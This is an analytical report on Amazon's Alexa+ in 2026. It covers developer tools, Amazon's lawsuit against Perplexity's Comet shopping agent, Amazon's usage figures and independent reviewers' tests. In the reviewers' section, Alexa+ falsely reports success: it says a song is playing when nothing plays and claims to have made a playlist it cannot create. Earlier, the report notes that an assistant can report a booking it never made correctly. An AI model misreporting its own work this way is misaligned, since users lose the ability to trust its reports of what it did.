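On 23 July 2026, Amazon announced three additions for companies that want to work with Alexa+: support for MCP (an open standard for connecting AI assistants to tools), a smart-home toolkit, and payment through Amazon Wallet. All of the methods for connecting were still in preview.

A company that uses the Category SDK has to adapt its API to Amazon's predefined commands, while one that uses MCP can bring the tools it has already built for other AI assistants. A program called Alexa+ for Builders inspects the company's MCP server, the software that offers those tools, and proposes a way to connect it. The program then produces a version that developers can try in a simulator.

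Letting companies bring their own tools saves them work, but it may make Alexa+ less predictable. Amazon can thoroughly test one set of restaurant commands and use it with many booking services. If ten travel companies each bring their own tools, Alexa+ has to handle ten ways of searching for a room or changing a date. A simulator lets developers find some problems before customers do, but it can't reproduce everything people say in a noisy kitchen.

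The smart-home toolkit does something similar for device makers. The first brands include Bosch, Whirlpool, iRobot, Ecovacs, Yale Home and PetSafe. Mistakes with these devices usually do less harm than a wrong booking, except when the device is a door lock.

Amazon Wallet is meant to help customers pay companies they have never used. Atom Tickets, Cengage, Fandango, Priceline and Taskrabbit planned to use it for purchases before the end of 2026. Atom Tickets wants customers to choose a film, a showing and their seats, and pay, "all via voice".

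A new customer will probably also need a phone. Amazon recommends the wallet partly because people don't have to switch to another device to create an account and enter a card number, but they still have to pick up a phone to scan a QR code or open a notification. That is faster than typing in a card number, and it provides some protection because speech from a child or a television can't complete the step.

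### How often do these tasks succeed?

Amazon's published figures on these tasks measure use. For example, Amazon says customers engage with connected services six times more, but repeated requests for the same taxi would also raise engagement. Judging reliability would require knowing how many people who asked for a booking got the right one, and how many gave up or had to correct it later.

A few successful trials would be weak evidence that Alexa+ is reliable. If a reviewer asks for ten restaurant bookings and all ten succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, because a system with that failure rate would complete ten bookings in a row about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰). To rule out a failure rate of 5% with the same confidence, the reviewer would need 59 successes in a row. The reviewer would also have to check each booking with the restaurant, since an assistant can report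 success when it has booked the wrong day or nothing.

Tests of other voice agents give some reason for caution about Alexa+. Zhang and colleagues' system completed 65% of its tasks, which would be far too low for a service that spends people's money. Alexa+ has an easier job when a partner offers a few clearly defined commands, and it can ask the customer to confirm. It is likely to do worse on an unfamiliar website, where it has to make more decisions and has less reliable information about the result.

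### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Amazon wants Alexa+ to be able to use other companies' websites, but it has gone to court to keep an agent from Perplexity, an AI search company, out of Amazon's store. The agent, which Perplexity calls the Assistant, is an optional part of its web browser, Comet.

*Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains how that agent, the Assistant, works. Perplexity's browser runs on the user's computer and loads Amazon's pages as any browser would. When the user asks for an item, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. The user has normally logged in to Amazon, so the Assistant can shop from that account.

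Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products would not be allowed in the store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity also declined to give the Assistant its own user-agent string, the text a browser sends to each website to identify itself. That string would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant.

On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyers demanded that Perplexity stop its agents from covertly entering Amazon's sites, objecting that the company had "persistently refused to operate transparently" (Kaba, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). Amazon sued four days later, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping for a real person (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff*, 2025).

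Perplexity replied that people have the right to choose their own AI assistant and that their login details stay on their own devices. It said Amazon should welcome easier shopping but was "more interested in serving you ads" (Sriram and Nair, 2025). Amazon has a financial reason to want people to look at its pages, since an agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable product bypasses sponsored listings. But Perplexity also has a commercial interest in the case, and Amazon can reasonably want to know which visitors are software, whatever it earns from ads.

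On 9 March 2026, a district court in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. The court reasoned that Perplexity needed permission from Amazon and not only from Amazon's customers. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals paused it until it could hear Perplexity's appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). Rijo's description of the injunction as keeping the Assistant out of Amazon accounts is therefore misleading.

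### Why the appeals court sided with Perplexity

The Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction on 4 August 2026. Amazon had relied mostly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. To win, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

The judges decided that Amazon would probably fail at the first step, showing that Perplexity had accessed its computers. They interpreted access as entering a computer system and treated the Assistant as a tool rather than a person. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) quotes their conclusion that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers". Perplexity's servers received screenshots and returned instructions but did not communicate directly with Amazon's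 servers. The judges contrasted this with an earlier case in which the company Power Ventures had used its own systems to cause messages to be sent on Facebook.

Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason. Amazon also argued that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price, but the court thought this was weak evidence of lasting harm. Judge Milan Smith wrote in the court's opinion that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

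The ruling covers only the two anti-hacking laws, and it is a judgment about who was likely to win, based on the evidence so far. The court left open whether Perplexity had broken Amazon's terms of service. It also said the result might be different for an agent that has more independence, or for one whose maker's servers connect directly to the website.

### The amended complaint and the block on Muse

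The Ninth Circuit rejected another request from Amazon on 10 September and left its August ruling in place. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon now relied on contract law instead of hacking law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon said evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted something Perplexity had told the judges. The alleged contradiction could matter a great deal if it concerns how those servers communicate with Amazon's, because the August ruling depended on that point.

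The case was still undecided in late September, and no injunction barred the Assistant from the store. Amazon may have a stronger claim under contract law, since its customers have agreed to its conditions of use. But Perplexity can answer that the customers, rather than Perplexity, made that agreement, and Amazon may not want to enforce it against people who are trying to buy something.

Amazon also started blocking Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta, on the evening of 20 September. Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove its store from Muse. After the block, people who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a message that an unauthorised AI agent was violating Amazon's conditions. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta said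 when it launched Muse that the agent can use passwords from secure storage without being able to see them.

According to Constantin, an Amazon spokesperson said that apps which buy things for customers should be open about it and accept a business's choice not to take part. She compared them to food delivery apps, which work with the restaurants they take orders for. Alexa+ meets this standard when it uses a partner's API or a website whose owner has agreed, because those businesses have chosen to take part. Amazon describes Alexa+ as going to "a developer's website", which suggests that it means the websites of companies that have agreed, but doesn't quite rule out others.

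If Alexa+ used a website against the site owner's wishes, the ruling for Perplexity might not protect Amazon. Perplexity's Comet browser sends its traffic through the user's computer. An Echo speaker without a screen has no browser, so Alexa+ presumably has to operate websites from Amazon's servers. Cooley warns that agents that don't go through the user's computer carry a greater legal risk, so Amazon could be easier to sue under the hacking law than Perplexity was.

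## How much is Alexa+ used?

Amazon said that tens of millions of people had joined early access by February 2026, and that users were talking to Alexa+ at least twice as much as people talked to the original Alexa. Nearly all the published figures come from Amazon, which doesn't define "customer" or specify the group it compares Alexa+ users with. The figures are therefore better evidence of how widely Amazon has distributed Alexa+ than of how often people use it.

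### From a million customers to "hundreds of millions"

Alexa+ passed a million customers in mid-2025. In Amazon's quarterly results that summer, Jassy said the company had "expanded Alexa+ to millions of customers" (Amazon, 2025). By January 2026, Amazon said it had "scaled to tens of millions of customers". A month later, Amazon wrote that tens of millions had "joined" early access. Rausch told TechCrunch that tens of millions were "using Alexa+ now" (Perez, 2026, *Alexa+, Amazon’s AI assistant, is now available to everyone in the U.S*).

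These verbs mean different things. Someone who joined in May 2025 and went back to the original Alexa in June still counts as having joined. "Using" sounds more like a count of active users, but Rausch didn't say over what period. None of these statements gives a daily or monthly count, which technology companies often report. "Tens of millions" could also mean anything from 20 million to 90 million.

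The number of customers may differ from the number of people using Alexa+. Prime gives Alexa+ to a whole household, so a family of four sharing an Echo could be one customer if Amazon counts accounts, or four if it counts the voices Alexa recognises. Two adults who share an Echo but have separate Amazon accounts could be two customers.

Some customers also never asked for Alexa+. Amazon began automatically upgrading Prime members before it gave the February figures, and did the same for Fire TV owners in August. According to EMARKETER's *Alexa+ rolls out by default and tests user trust*, switching a product on by default delivers "instant scale". Someone who asks their television for the weather may therefore count as an Alexa+ user without knowing that anything has changed.

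On the 29 April earnings call, Jassy said early access had expanded to "millions more Prime members" in Mexico, Britain, Italy and Spain, but he did not give a new total, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

Amazon (2026) gave the largest number at its device launch on 28 October, when it announced that "hundreds of millions of customers are using the new Alexa experiences". Amazon didn't define "new Alexa experiences", and the phrase probably covers more than Alexa+, so the number probably isn't comparable with the tens of millions in February.

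It probably includes Alexa for Shopping, the assistant in Amazon's store, which replaced Rufus in May 2026. Retail Dive (2026) reported that more than 350 million shoppers had used the assistant in the 12 months to the summer, and *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse* (Constantin, 2026) put the figure at more than 400 million by late October. Both totals must include people who used Rufus, because the new name was only months old. PYMNTS's *Amazon Puts AI Agents to Work as Sales Top $200 Billion* describes the shopping assistant as a combination of Rufus and Alexa+, so Amazon has some reason to call it a new Alexa experience. But people who use it to compare products may never have used Alexa+ at home.

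EMARKETER's forecast makes it even less likely that Amazon meant Alexa+ alone. The research firm expected 22.7% of the US population, or roughly 78 million people, to use any version of Alexa during the year. "Hundreds of millions" means at least 200 million, so Alexa+ would need more than 120 million users in other countries, and it was still in early access in nearly all of those. The forecast could be too low, and EMARKETER may define a user more strictly than Amazon does, but the forecast would have to be very wrong to account for the difference. "Tens of millions" is still the better-supported figure for Alexa+ itself.

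### Twice as much as whom?

Amazon has also published several ratios showing how much more people do with Alexa+. The table combines the January and February figures, including those Rausch gave TechCrunch.

| Activity | January–February 2026 | April 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to Alexa | Twice the conversations; "more than twice as much overall"; two to three times the conversations | Twice as much, and for longer | "Two to three times more" |
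| Buying things | Three times the purchases | "Three times more", on devices | – |
| Asking for recipes | Five times the requests | – | – |
| Streaming music | 25% more | 25% more | – |
| Controlling the home | – | 50% more | – |

Technology Magazine's *How is Andy Jassy Driving Amazon’s AI and Cloud Expansion?* reported from Amazon's results for the third quarter of 2025 that customers were using Alexa+ four times more than the original version. This figure is the magazine's paraphrase and is well above what Amazon itself said about overall use a few months later. It may come from a narrower measure, so Amazon's own wording is safer to rely on.

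Amazon does not specify whose use of the original Alexa was the baseline. Perez wrote that people had two to three times more conversations "compared with the original Alexa", and Jassy made the April comparison with "Alexa", but neither identified the group of users. Amazon might have compared customers with their own habits before the upgrade, or with other people who still had the original Alexa.

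Comparing Alexa+ users with people who kept the original Alexa could greatly overstate the upgrade's effect, because people who volunteer for a new assistant probably liked the old one more than most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that volunteers made 10 requests a day to the original Alexa and now make 11 to Alexa+, while people who stayed with the original make 5. Amazon could truthfully report that Alexa+ users are 2.2 times as active (11 ÷ 5), even though the upgrade raised the volunteers' use by only 10%.

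Amazon already had the data to avoid most of this problem. It admitted people from a waitlist in waves, so for months some volunteers had Alexa+ while others were still waiting. Comparing the two groups would give 11 requests against 10 in the example. Amazon would have to leave out the people who got priority by buying a display, and ideally it would have admitted the rest at random. Amazon mentions no such comparison in any of the statements in the table.

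If keen volunteers accounted for the whole doubling, the ratio should have fallen once Amazon automatically upgraded people who had not asked. For example, if one user in ten is a volunteer and Alexa+ makes everyone 10% more active, the average rises from 5.5 requests a day to 6.05, which is far from double. But Amazon was still reporting "two to three times more" in October, which is some evidence that use really did grow.

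This isn't strong evidence, though. The October ratio followed directly from the claim about "new Alexa experiences", so it may not describe Alexa+ alone. The comparison group may also have changed. By then, many of the Americans still using the original Alexa on a speaker had no Prime membership. If they made only two requests a day, Alexa+ users at 6.05 would look three times as active, even though their own use had again risen by just 10%. The April ratios for purchases and music also match those from January and February, so Jassy may have been repeating an old measurement.

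An average can also double when most households' use hasn't changed. If ten households each make 5 requests a day, and one goes up to 60 because a teenager starts having long conversations with Alexa+, the average rises from 5 to 10.5. Amazon could settle whether typical use has risen by publishing the median, the use of the household in the middle, which would still be 5 in this example.

Even so, people probably talk to Alexa somewhat more now, since Alexa+ can keep listening after it answers so that they can ask a follow-up question. But this also makes the count harder to interpret, because three questions about one recipe might be one conversation or three interactions. A person who repeats a misunderstood request also adds to the number of interactions without getting more done.

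### Purchases, recipes and music

The music figure is probably the most informative of Amazon's ratios. According to Perez, streams increased by 25% after customers upgraded, which suggests that Amazon compared people with their own earlier listening. Such a comparison avoids differences between volunteers and everyone else. But the increase could have other causes. Many people got early access by buying a new Echo, and a new speaker may lead people to play more music whatever software it runs. People also tend to use a new product more in its first weeks.

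Even if accurate, the 25% increase is far smaller than the doubling of conversations. This may be because people already used the original Alexa for music and had less room to do more, or because the conversation figure compares different people. Amazon's statements don't show which explanation is right.

The starting level for purchases is missing, but people rarely used the original Alexa for shopping, so a threefold rise could be small in absolute terms, such as a household going from one voice purchase a year to three. In his letter to shareholders about 2025, Amazon's chief executive specified purchases completed "on devices". If a family used to reorder detergent on a phone and now asks its Echo, purchases on devices go up even though the family spends the same amount.

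EMARKETER's *Early Alexa+ use shows agentic voice drives sales* takes the same ratio from Modern Retail but draws a much stronger conclusion, attributing the gains to a shift toward longer, conversational shopping. That could be part of the explanation, since Alexa+ can help people compare products before buying. But the ratio alone can't show that Alexa+ caused the extra purchases, because the people who wanted it first may also have been the most willing to shop by voice.

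It is also unclear whether the recipe figure is a rate per customer or a total. In January Amazon listed "five times the recipe requests" among the ways people had changed their use of the assistant, which suggests a rate per customer. Perez described recipes as a feature that had seen "5x growth", which could refer to total requests. The total could have grown fivefold without anyone asking for recipes more often, because Alexa+ went from millions of customers to tens of millions in about half a year.

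Jassy told investors in July that people who try Alexa+ join Prime at nearly 25% higher rates, according to Retail Dive. For example, if 4 in 100 other shoppers joined over some period, about 5 in 100 people who tried Alexa+ would. The difference may partly reflect who chooses to try Alexa+. The full assistant comes free with Prime, so people already thinking of joining have a good reason to try the free chat first.

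Amazon has published less about what people use Alexa+ for than about how much they use it. It said in February that customers had moved from "simple, formulaic requests to much deeper, more complex interactions". But it reports that the most popular uses on Fire TV include checking the weather, sports scores and timers, much as people used the original Alexa. Both can be true, since people tend to ask short questions on a television and longer ones on Alexa.com. Perez noted in February that Amazon had not shared adoption numbers for bookings and other agentic tasks.

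### Measures from outside Amazon

Independent figures are scarce. EMARKETER forecast that 78 million Americans would use some version of Alexa. It expected the automatic upgrades to bring Alexa+ to a majority of them, partly because Amazon says 97% of its devices support the new assistant. That would be more than 39 million people, which fits Amazon's "tens of millions". But the forecast only estimates how many people the upgrade would reach, and doesn't measure how many used Alexa+ afterward.

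Web traffic is even less helpful for measuring use. Similarweb (2026), which estimates visits to websites, listed the analytics firm npaw.com and the survey company SurveyMonkey among alexa.com's closest competitors in March. Neither is an obvious competitor to a chatbot. They were probably listed because the address used to belong to Alexa Internet, a website-ranking service that Amazon closed in 2022. Some visitors may still be looking for the old service, so visits to the site can't all be assumed to be for Alexa+.

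Even accurate counts of visits to Alexa.com or downloads of the Alexa app would miss most use of Alexa+, because people talk to it largely through speakers, displays and televisions. Those requests go to Amazon's servers, where outside firms can't count them. Some app downloads may also date from years ago, when people installed the app to set up an Echo. A survey could reach speaker owners directly, but some of them may not know which version they have after an automatic upgrade. Asking people to check their device's settings, or recruiting a panel that agrees to share its Alexa history, would work better.

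### How many people go back

Rausch told TechCrunch in February that the share of users who had returned to the original Alexa was in the "low single digits". If that means 1% to 3%, and "tens of millions" means at least 20 million customers, at least 200,000 to 600,000 had gone back by the general release.

Perez took the low rate to suggest that most customers were not unhappy enough with Alexa+ to give it up. That is reasonable for early access, when most users had chosen the assistant and would presumably have noticed if it was worse, but it may not hold for people Amazon upgraded automatically. Some of them had had Alexa+ for less than three weeks when Rausch gave the figure, and anyone who did not know the command "Alexa, exit Alexa+" would have had to look it up.

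The opt-out rate also doesn't count people who stay on Alexa+ but use it less or not at all, such as those who stop conversing with it and only set timers, or who unplug the speaker. Outsiders could measure this only if Amazon published how many people still use Alexa+ several months after upgrading, and how often. Amazon told TechCrunch it would keep the option to go back to the original Alexa but couldn't say for how long.

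## What did reviewers and users find?

Reviewers mostly found Alexa+ better than the original Alexa at conversation and at understanding loosely worded requests. They also found it slower, and less dependable at some simple jobs the old assistant had done well. Amazon automatically upgraded many Prime members' devices around the turn of 2026, and they complained about both that decision and the assistant.

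### Who tested it

Most of the longer reviews come from early access. Tuohy reviewed the assistant for The Verge in *Alexa Plus is smarter — but it’s not yet smart enough* after a few months of use, just before Amazon launched new Echo devices in autumn 2025. Daniel Wroclawski got access that October and tried it with his family for Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon’s Assistant Desperately Needed* (2025). Tom's Guide published *I spent the last two weeks testing Alexa+* and an account of three months with the assistant.

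Two other testers published reviews after the US release. David Pogue, who publishes on Substack as pogueman, gave Alexa+ 135 tasks for *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment*, and it got about half right. Martin Thalberg, a German commentator and longtime Alexa user, gave up on the new version after a week and explained why in mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026).

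| Tester | Devices | Length of test | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's Guide, shorter trial | Echo Show 15 and Echo Show 5 | Two weeks | Early access |
| Tom's Guide, longer trial | Echo Show 21 | Three months | Early access |
| Tuohy | Echo Show 15 and Echo Show 21 | A few months | Up to autumn 2025 |
| Consumer Reports | Mainly a first-generation Echo Show 15 | Several weeks | From October 2025 |
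| Pogue | 11-inch Echo Show, lent by Amazon | 135 tasks | Summer 2026 |
| mobiFlip | Several Echo devices at home | One week | Published November 2026 |

Most of these people worked mainly with displays, while many households have only a speaker. The two-week review in Tom's Guide called the new screen layout a major improvement only "as long as you have a big screen". Some reviewers also own far more connected devices than most people. Wroclawski has over 70, which gives Alexa+ more chances both to be useful and to fail.

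Alexa+ succeeded at about half of the tasks Pogue tried. Many of them came from Amazon's marketing page, "50+ things to try with Alexa+", so the list leaned towards showy features such as making a podcast. Several failures also came from a single problem with a music account. A household that mostly checks the weather and controls the lights would probably see fewer failures. But the test was a fair one of what Amazon advertises, and half is a poor result by that standard.

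### Conversation and follow-up questions

Even critical reviewers liked talking to Alexa+. 9to5Mac reported that Kevin Roose of The New York Times found its conversation more fluid but thought it too buggy to recommend. Tuohy could hesitate, interrupt and change a request halfway through without repeating "Alexa" each time.

The clearest improvement was in understanding children. Wroclawski's five-year-old son used to confuse the old Alexa with pauses and repeated words, and it often replied that it wasn't sure how to help. Alexa+ understood him almost every time. Tom's Guide's *I upgraded to Alexa+ for my busy family* found much the same with children who talked fast, used slang and called out from across the room. Both accounts are parents' impressions of their own families.

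Alexa+ was also good with calendars. It added an event for the first and third Tuesdays of every month to Wroclawski's Google calendar on the first try, and Pogue found that commands for moving appointments worked flawlessly.

Alexa+ was less consistent at remembering information. Consumer Reports reports that after Wroclawski uploaded a photograph of an apple pie recipe, Alexa+ recalled the exact ingredients. Two weeks later, it could not identify the recipe he meant until he prompted it further.

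Some conversations went wrong within seconds. When Pogue ordered Thai food, Alexa+ asked whether to use Grubhub or Uber Eats, and he had to say Grubhub four times before it stopped asking. In another test, Alexa+ asked how soon he needed a plumber and showed four possible answers on the screen. He chose one of them, "ASAP", and it replied, "I'm Alexa, not Shaq." Pogue guessed that it had heard "Hey Shaq". An old-fashioned menu that listened only for the four answers would probably have avoided the mistake.

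### Lights, fans and routines

The original Alexa needed users to say a device's name, such as "kitchen sink light". Wroclawski could ask Alexa+ for "the light over the sink", or say that the bathroom was damp and it would turn on the exhaust fan. With one request, Tuohy dimmed the lights, lowered the thermostat, locked the front door, turned off the upstairs lights and set a reminder for the rubbish.

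Reviewers also liked creating routines by voice. People previously had to build them in the Alexa app from conditions and checkboxes. Wroclawski asked Alexa+ to turn on the garden lights if a camera detected movement in the middle of the night, and it created a routine that ran from 10 pm to 6 am. Tom's Guide, in its three-month review, called the feature a huge time-saver.

Alexa+ handled some difficult tasks but failed at an easy one. The old assistant had reliably turned on Tuohy's bathroom fan for 15 minutes when asked. Alexa+ sometimes turned the fan on and never turned it off. At other times it created a routine and then didn't run it. About a dozen attempts produced no consistent result. Tuohy suspected that the language model had misinterpreted the request or that the fan's API lacked the right command. Either explanation would fit how the system works, because the model has to turn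 one sentence into an immediate action and a later one.

Tuohy saw no dangerous errors, such as Alexa+ unlocking a door without being asked. That matters more than what happened with the fan, though a few months in one house can't rule out a rare fault.

Alexa+ also had trouble with smart-home devices. At first, it did not recognise the motorised curtain in Wroclawski's kitchen, even though he had added it to the app. Weeks later, it began to control the curtain normally. Alexa+ could report the temperature from Pogue's Ecobee thermostats but could not change it, and the Alexa app listed a Sonos speaker as a smart light. Consumer Reports found the app's smart-home controls buggy and slow.

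Thalberg thought many people had bought Alexa as a remote control for the home, and said it had been useful for lights, timers, alarms, shopping lists and radio. In his view, Amazon had made the assistant cleverer but spoiled what already worked. People who use Alexa this way gain little from better conversation, so even a small loss of reliability can leave them worse off after the upgrade.

### "Take Five" and other music requests

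Playing a named song is one of the most common things people ask Alexa to do, and it gave Pogue some of the worst results. He asked for "Take Five" by Dave Brubeck and got Wes Montgomery. After he objected, Alexa+ announced the right recording but played Gerry Mulligan. On the third attempt, it played nothing but said the song should be playing.

Pogue spent hours finding out that Alexa+ had treated his Spotify account as a free one, which doesn't allow requests for individual songs. The requests worked after he removed the account and added it again. The original mistake was small, but false reports of success had hidden it. Alexa+ also reported making a playlist of Broadway opening numbers when he asked for one, though it can create custom playlists only on Amazon Music.

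Other services may work better. AppleInsider (2026) found that Apple Music worked better with Alexa+ than it ever had with the original Alexa. Its staff had tried the assistant by the day of the US release and were generally positive.

### Wrong answers

Wroclawski thought Alexa+ was as good a source of general knowledge as other chatbots, with the same risk of errors. It once gave the wrong day for a forecast snowstorm. Pogue got correct answers about a train time into New York and the number of cases in a disease outbreak, but Alexa+ credited Ryan Gosling with four films and shows he had not appeared in.

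Alexa+ also made mistakes about Amazon's own products. When Pogue asked how to see a history of his commands, it directed him to buttons that did not exist in the Alexa app. It quoted a laptop at $639 while the screen showed an Amazon listing at $696. Grounding should make such errors less likely, since Amazon has the app's instructions and the store's prices. The price on the screen was right, so the problem was probably in how Alexa+ found or used the available facts.

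### Slow replies and long ones

In autumn 2025, Tuohy sometimes waited up to 15 seconds for Alexa+ to respond. Lights and thermostats reacted quickly, but requests for the weather or a song could take more than 10 seconds. She assumed that the quick devices used Matter, a standard that lets smart-home products communicate directly within the home.

The evidence that Alexa+ has become faster since then is mixed. Moauro complained about its speed in Italy in June 2026. Pogue's long list of faults from the same summer doesn't include slow replies in general, but he was using a new display in the United States, so the hardware or the country may explain the difference as much as better software.

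Alexa+'s long answers suit some questions better than others. Wroclawski's son enjoyed detailed replies, with pictures and videos, to questions such as how people make aeroplanes. Such long replies would be tiresome when someone asks for the time. Customers who want shorter replies can choose the Brief style.

### A peppy voice

Alexa+ has eight voices, including a more natural version of the original. Wroclawski first picked a peppier one, but his wife disliked it and he changed back. TechRadar reported that some users in online forums complained of a "Valley Girl" cadence. Engadget's *Alexa+ preview* called the assistant smarter but "needier". When the reviewer asked what to consider in a review, Alexa+ suggested its natural voice, emotional intelligence and humour.

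Alexa+'s cheerfulness grates most when it makes a mistake. After playing the wrong song, it told Pogue that they were "on a musical time warp", then played another wrong one. Tuohy had been hearing the new voice for weeks when the old Alexa's stiff voice once came back to apologise for an error.

Siegler argued in *Grading Alexa+ on a Curve* that reviewers kept calling Alexa+ an upgrade while describing a downgrade. He suggested that Amazon could have kept "Alexa" for tasks and given the new chatbot a different name until it was ready. Siegler was commenting on other people's tests, mainly Tuohy's. The bathroom fan supports his argument, but Wroclawski had been moving his smart home away from Alexa and stopped because of the new version.

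### Amazon's answer to Pogue

Pogue sent Amazon a list of the faults, and with his permission its engineers reviewed his whole history with the assistant. The company replied that "this account does not reflect the experience most customers are having". It had started fixing several of the bugs and was investigating others.

Amazon gave no failure rate to support the first part of that answer, though that part may be true, given how Pogue chose the tasks. But some of the failures were in examples that Amazon had published. In one, Amazon told customers to send Alexa+ a picture of a concert poster and have it text a friend, although Alexa+ could not yet send texts. In another, Amazon promised that Alexa+ would announce a pizza in "a fun and quirky way". After Amazon's press office suggested a better wording for that request, the Echo just played a recording of Pogue's voice.

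### The automatic upgrades

Amazon began upgrading Prime members without asking them, slightly earlier than the mid-January date that Android Authority gave at the time of the general release. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported on 30 December that members were already receiving emails about the upgrade, and suggested that Amazon was doing this because too few people had opted in. Within weeks Amazon was claiming tens of millions of customers, so this explanation is doubtful.

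Users learned of the change in different ways. VICE's *Amazon Is Annoying Its User Base With Automatic Alexa+ Updates* (2026) quoted a notice that appeared on Echo devices before the upgrade. In it, Amazon called the new assistant "more delightful", promised a confirmation email and gave the command for switching back. But TechRepublic's *Amazon Starts Auto-Upgrading Prime Members to Alexa+ Without Warning* reported that many users noticed only when Alexa sounded or behaved differently. The two accounts can both be right, because people in another room could miss a notice on an Echo display, and an email to the account holder doesn't reach the rest of the household.

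On Reddit, some users welcomed a more capable assistant. Others reported slow replies and trouble with simple requests, such as playing Christmas songs. TechRadar's *Amazon is pushing Alexa+ upgrades on Prime members* quoted one user who told Amazon to "stop shoving it down my throat". According to TechRepublic, complaints about performance tended to be secondary to complaints about how Amazon had delivered the upgrade. Many people wanted to be able to refuse the upgrade beforehand instead of having to reverse it.

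These threads are good evidence that the problems exist, but not of how common they are. Satisfied users have less reason to post, and if only one in a thousand of 20 million customers had a bad experience, that would be 20,000 people, enough to fill a forum for months. A survey of a random sample of upgraded households would give a much better estimate. The low opt-out rate that Amazon reported in February is a useful but limited check on the anger online.

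### Getting the original Alexa back

TechRadar explained that people who leave Alexa+ by saying "Alexa, exit Alexa+" can return by saying "Alexa, enter Alexa+". In *Amazon's Forcing Alexa Plus On Prime Members*, a Make Tech Easier writer said they had tried Alexa+ voluntarily, hated it and gone back to "the much more useful original Alexa".

Android Authority's *Amazon is forcibly upgrading Prime members to Alexa Plus* (2026) reported that one user who switched back to the original Alexa felt "flooded by ads" and returned to Alexa+ to escape them. Another user recommended changing the device's language to Canadian English, which supposedly stopped the ads. These are two people's accounts, and neither shows that Amazon deliberately made the original Alexa worse.

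It is unclear how long users will be able to keep the original Alexa. Tom's Guide's *Alexa+ devices* quoted a help page on which Amazon promised people who preferred it that "it will remain available on your devices", without giving an end date. Amazon would not commit to an end date in February 2026 either. Thalberg was able to switch off Alexa+ in Germany that autumn, but Germany was still in early access, so Amazon's policy there may differ from its US policy.

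### Blind and older users

Smart speakers matter more to some disabled people than to most customers. David Ward, who spent nearly ten years teaching blind and partially sighted people to use technology, told Blind Level Tech that a $50 Echo Dot could replace several talking gadgets that used to cost $100 or more each. It could tell the time, check a calendar and remind someone to take their medicine. Ward and the programme's host also discussed what still felt unfinished in Alexa+, including the difficulty of making it work naturally with older Alexa skills, the voice apps that outside developers built for the original assistant.

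Blind users argued about early access because it began on devices with screens. *New Amazon Eccho Subscription Service (A Lady Plus)* (mr grieves, 2025) started the discussion on AppleVis, a website for blind and partially sighted people. One member, Kyler G, objected that many blind people owned only speakers and that "exclusion during launch is still exclusion". Another, Khomus, answered that an Echo Show can also be used by voice, and that sighted people without one had to wait too. Amazon later brought Alexa+ to its speakers, so users no longer needed a device with a screen. Few people in the discussion had used Alexa+, so it is better evidence of what they wanted than of how well Alexa+ worked. For example, mr grieves wanted to ask once for the lights and have them come on.

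There are few reports from blind people who have used Alexa+. Notes for an episode of Double Tap, a podcast on technology for blind people, describe a listener who found podcast playback, cameras and smart-home controls useful (*Alexa Plus, Robot Vacuums & Braille*). Amazon's help page *Accessibility for Alexa* lists an Alexa+ feature that identifies objects through a device's camera.

TechRadar reported a complaint that Alexa+ could not read Kindle books aloud, which would be a minor annoyance to some people but a serious loss to someone who can't read print. In its list of accessibility features, Amazon includes a Kindle reader for Echo displays but doesn't specify whether it works with Alexa+.

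A Tom's Guide reviewer worried that Alexa+ might be too complicated for an older relative who keeps an Echo mainly to call for help in an emergency. This concern was not based on a test. Automatic upgrades make it more pressing, because such a person may suddenly hear a different voice and not know which command brings back the old one.

### Old Echo devices

Amazon's *Compatibility of Alexa+ with Alexa Built-in Devices* lists the devices that can't run the new assistant, including the first two generations of the Echo and Echo Show, the first Echo Dot and Echo Spot, the Amazon Tap and some older tablets and televisions. These keep the original Alexa even when the other devices in the household have Alexa+. A family may have to remember that they can say "the light over the sink" to the display in the kitchen but not to the old speaker upstairs.

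At the start of July 2026, several owners of first-generation Echos reported that their speakers had become slow or stopped responding, according to Android Authority's *Older Amazon Echo speakers are acting up* (2026). This problem is easy to confuse with the Alexa+ upgrade, but these speakers can't run Alexa+. Amazon did not explain the fault, though it offered one owner a discount on a newer model. The article's reader poll drew 1,091 votes, but it covered only whether the speakers still worked.

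In October, Amazon removed some voice commands from the first Echo Studio, the second Echo Plus and the third- and fourth-generation Echo. The commands controlled the AUX input, the socket for connecting a music player by cable. Keverenge (2026), in *Amazon is taking away this Alexa feature from Echo speakers*, reported that the socket still worked and that owners could manage it in the Alexa app. None of those models is on Amazon's list of devices incompatible with Alexa+, so some owners may have blamed Alexa+ for the loss of commands that Amazon had withdrawn separately.

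## What household data does Alexa+ collect?

Alexa+ collects what people say and type to it, the documents and email accounts they share, what they buy, and information from connected devices and cameras. Customers can delete much of this, but Amazon keeps some of what it learned from a conversation even after they delete it.

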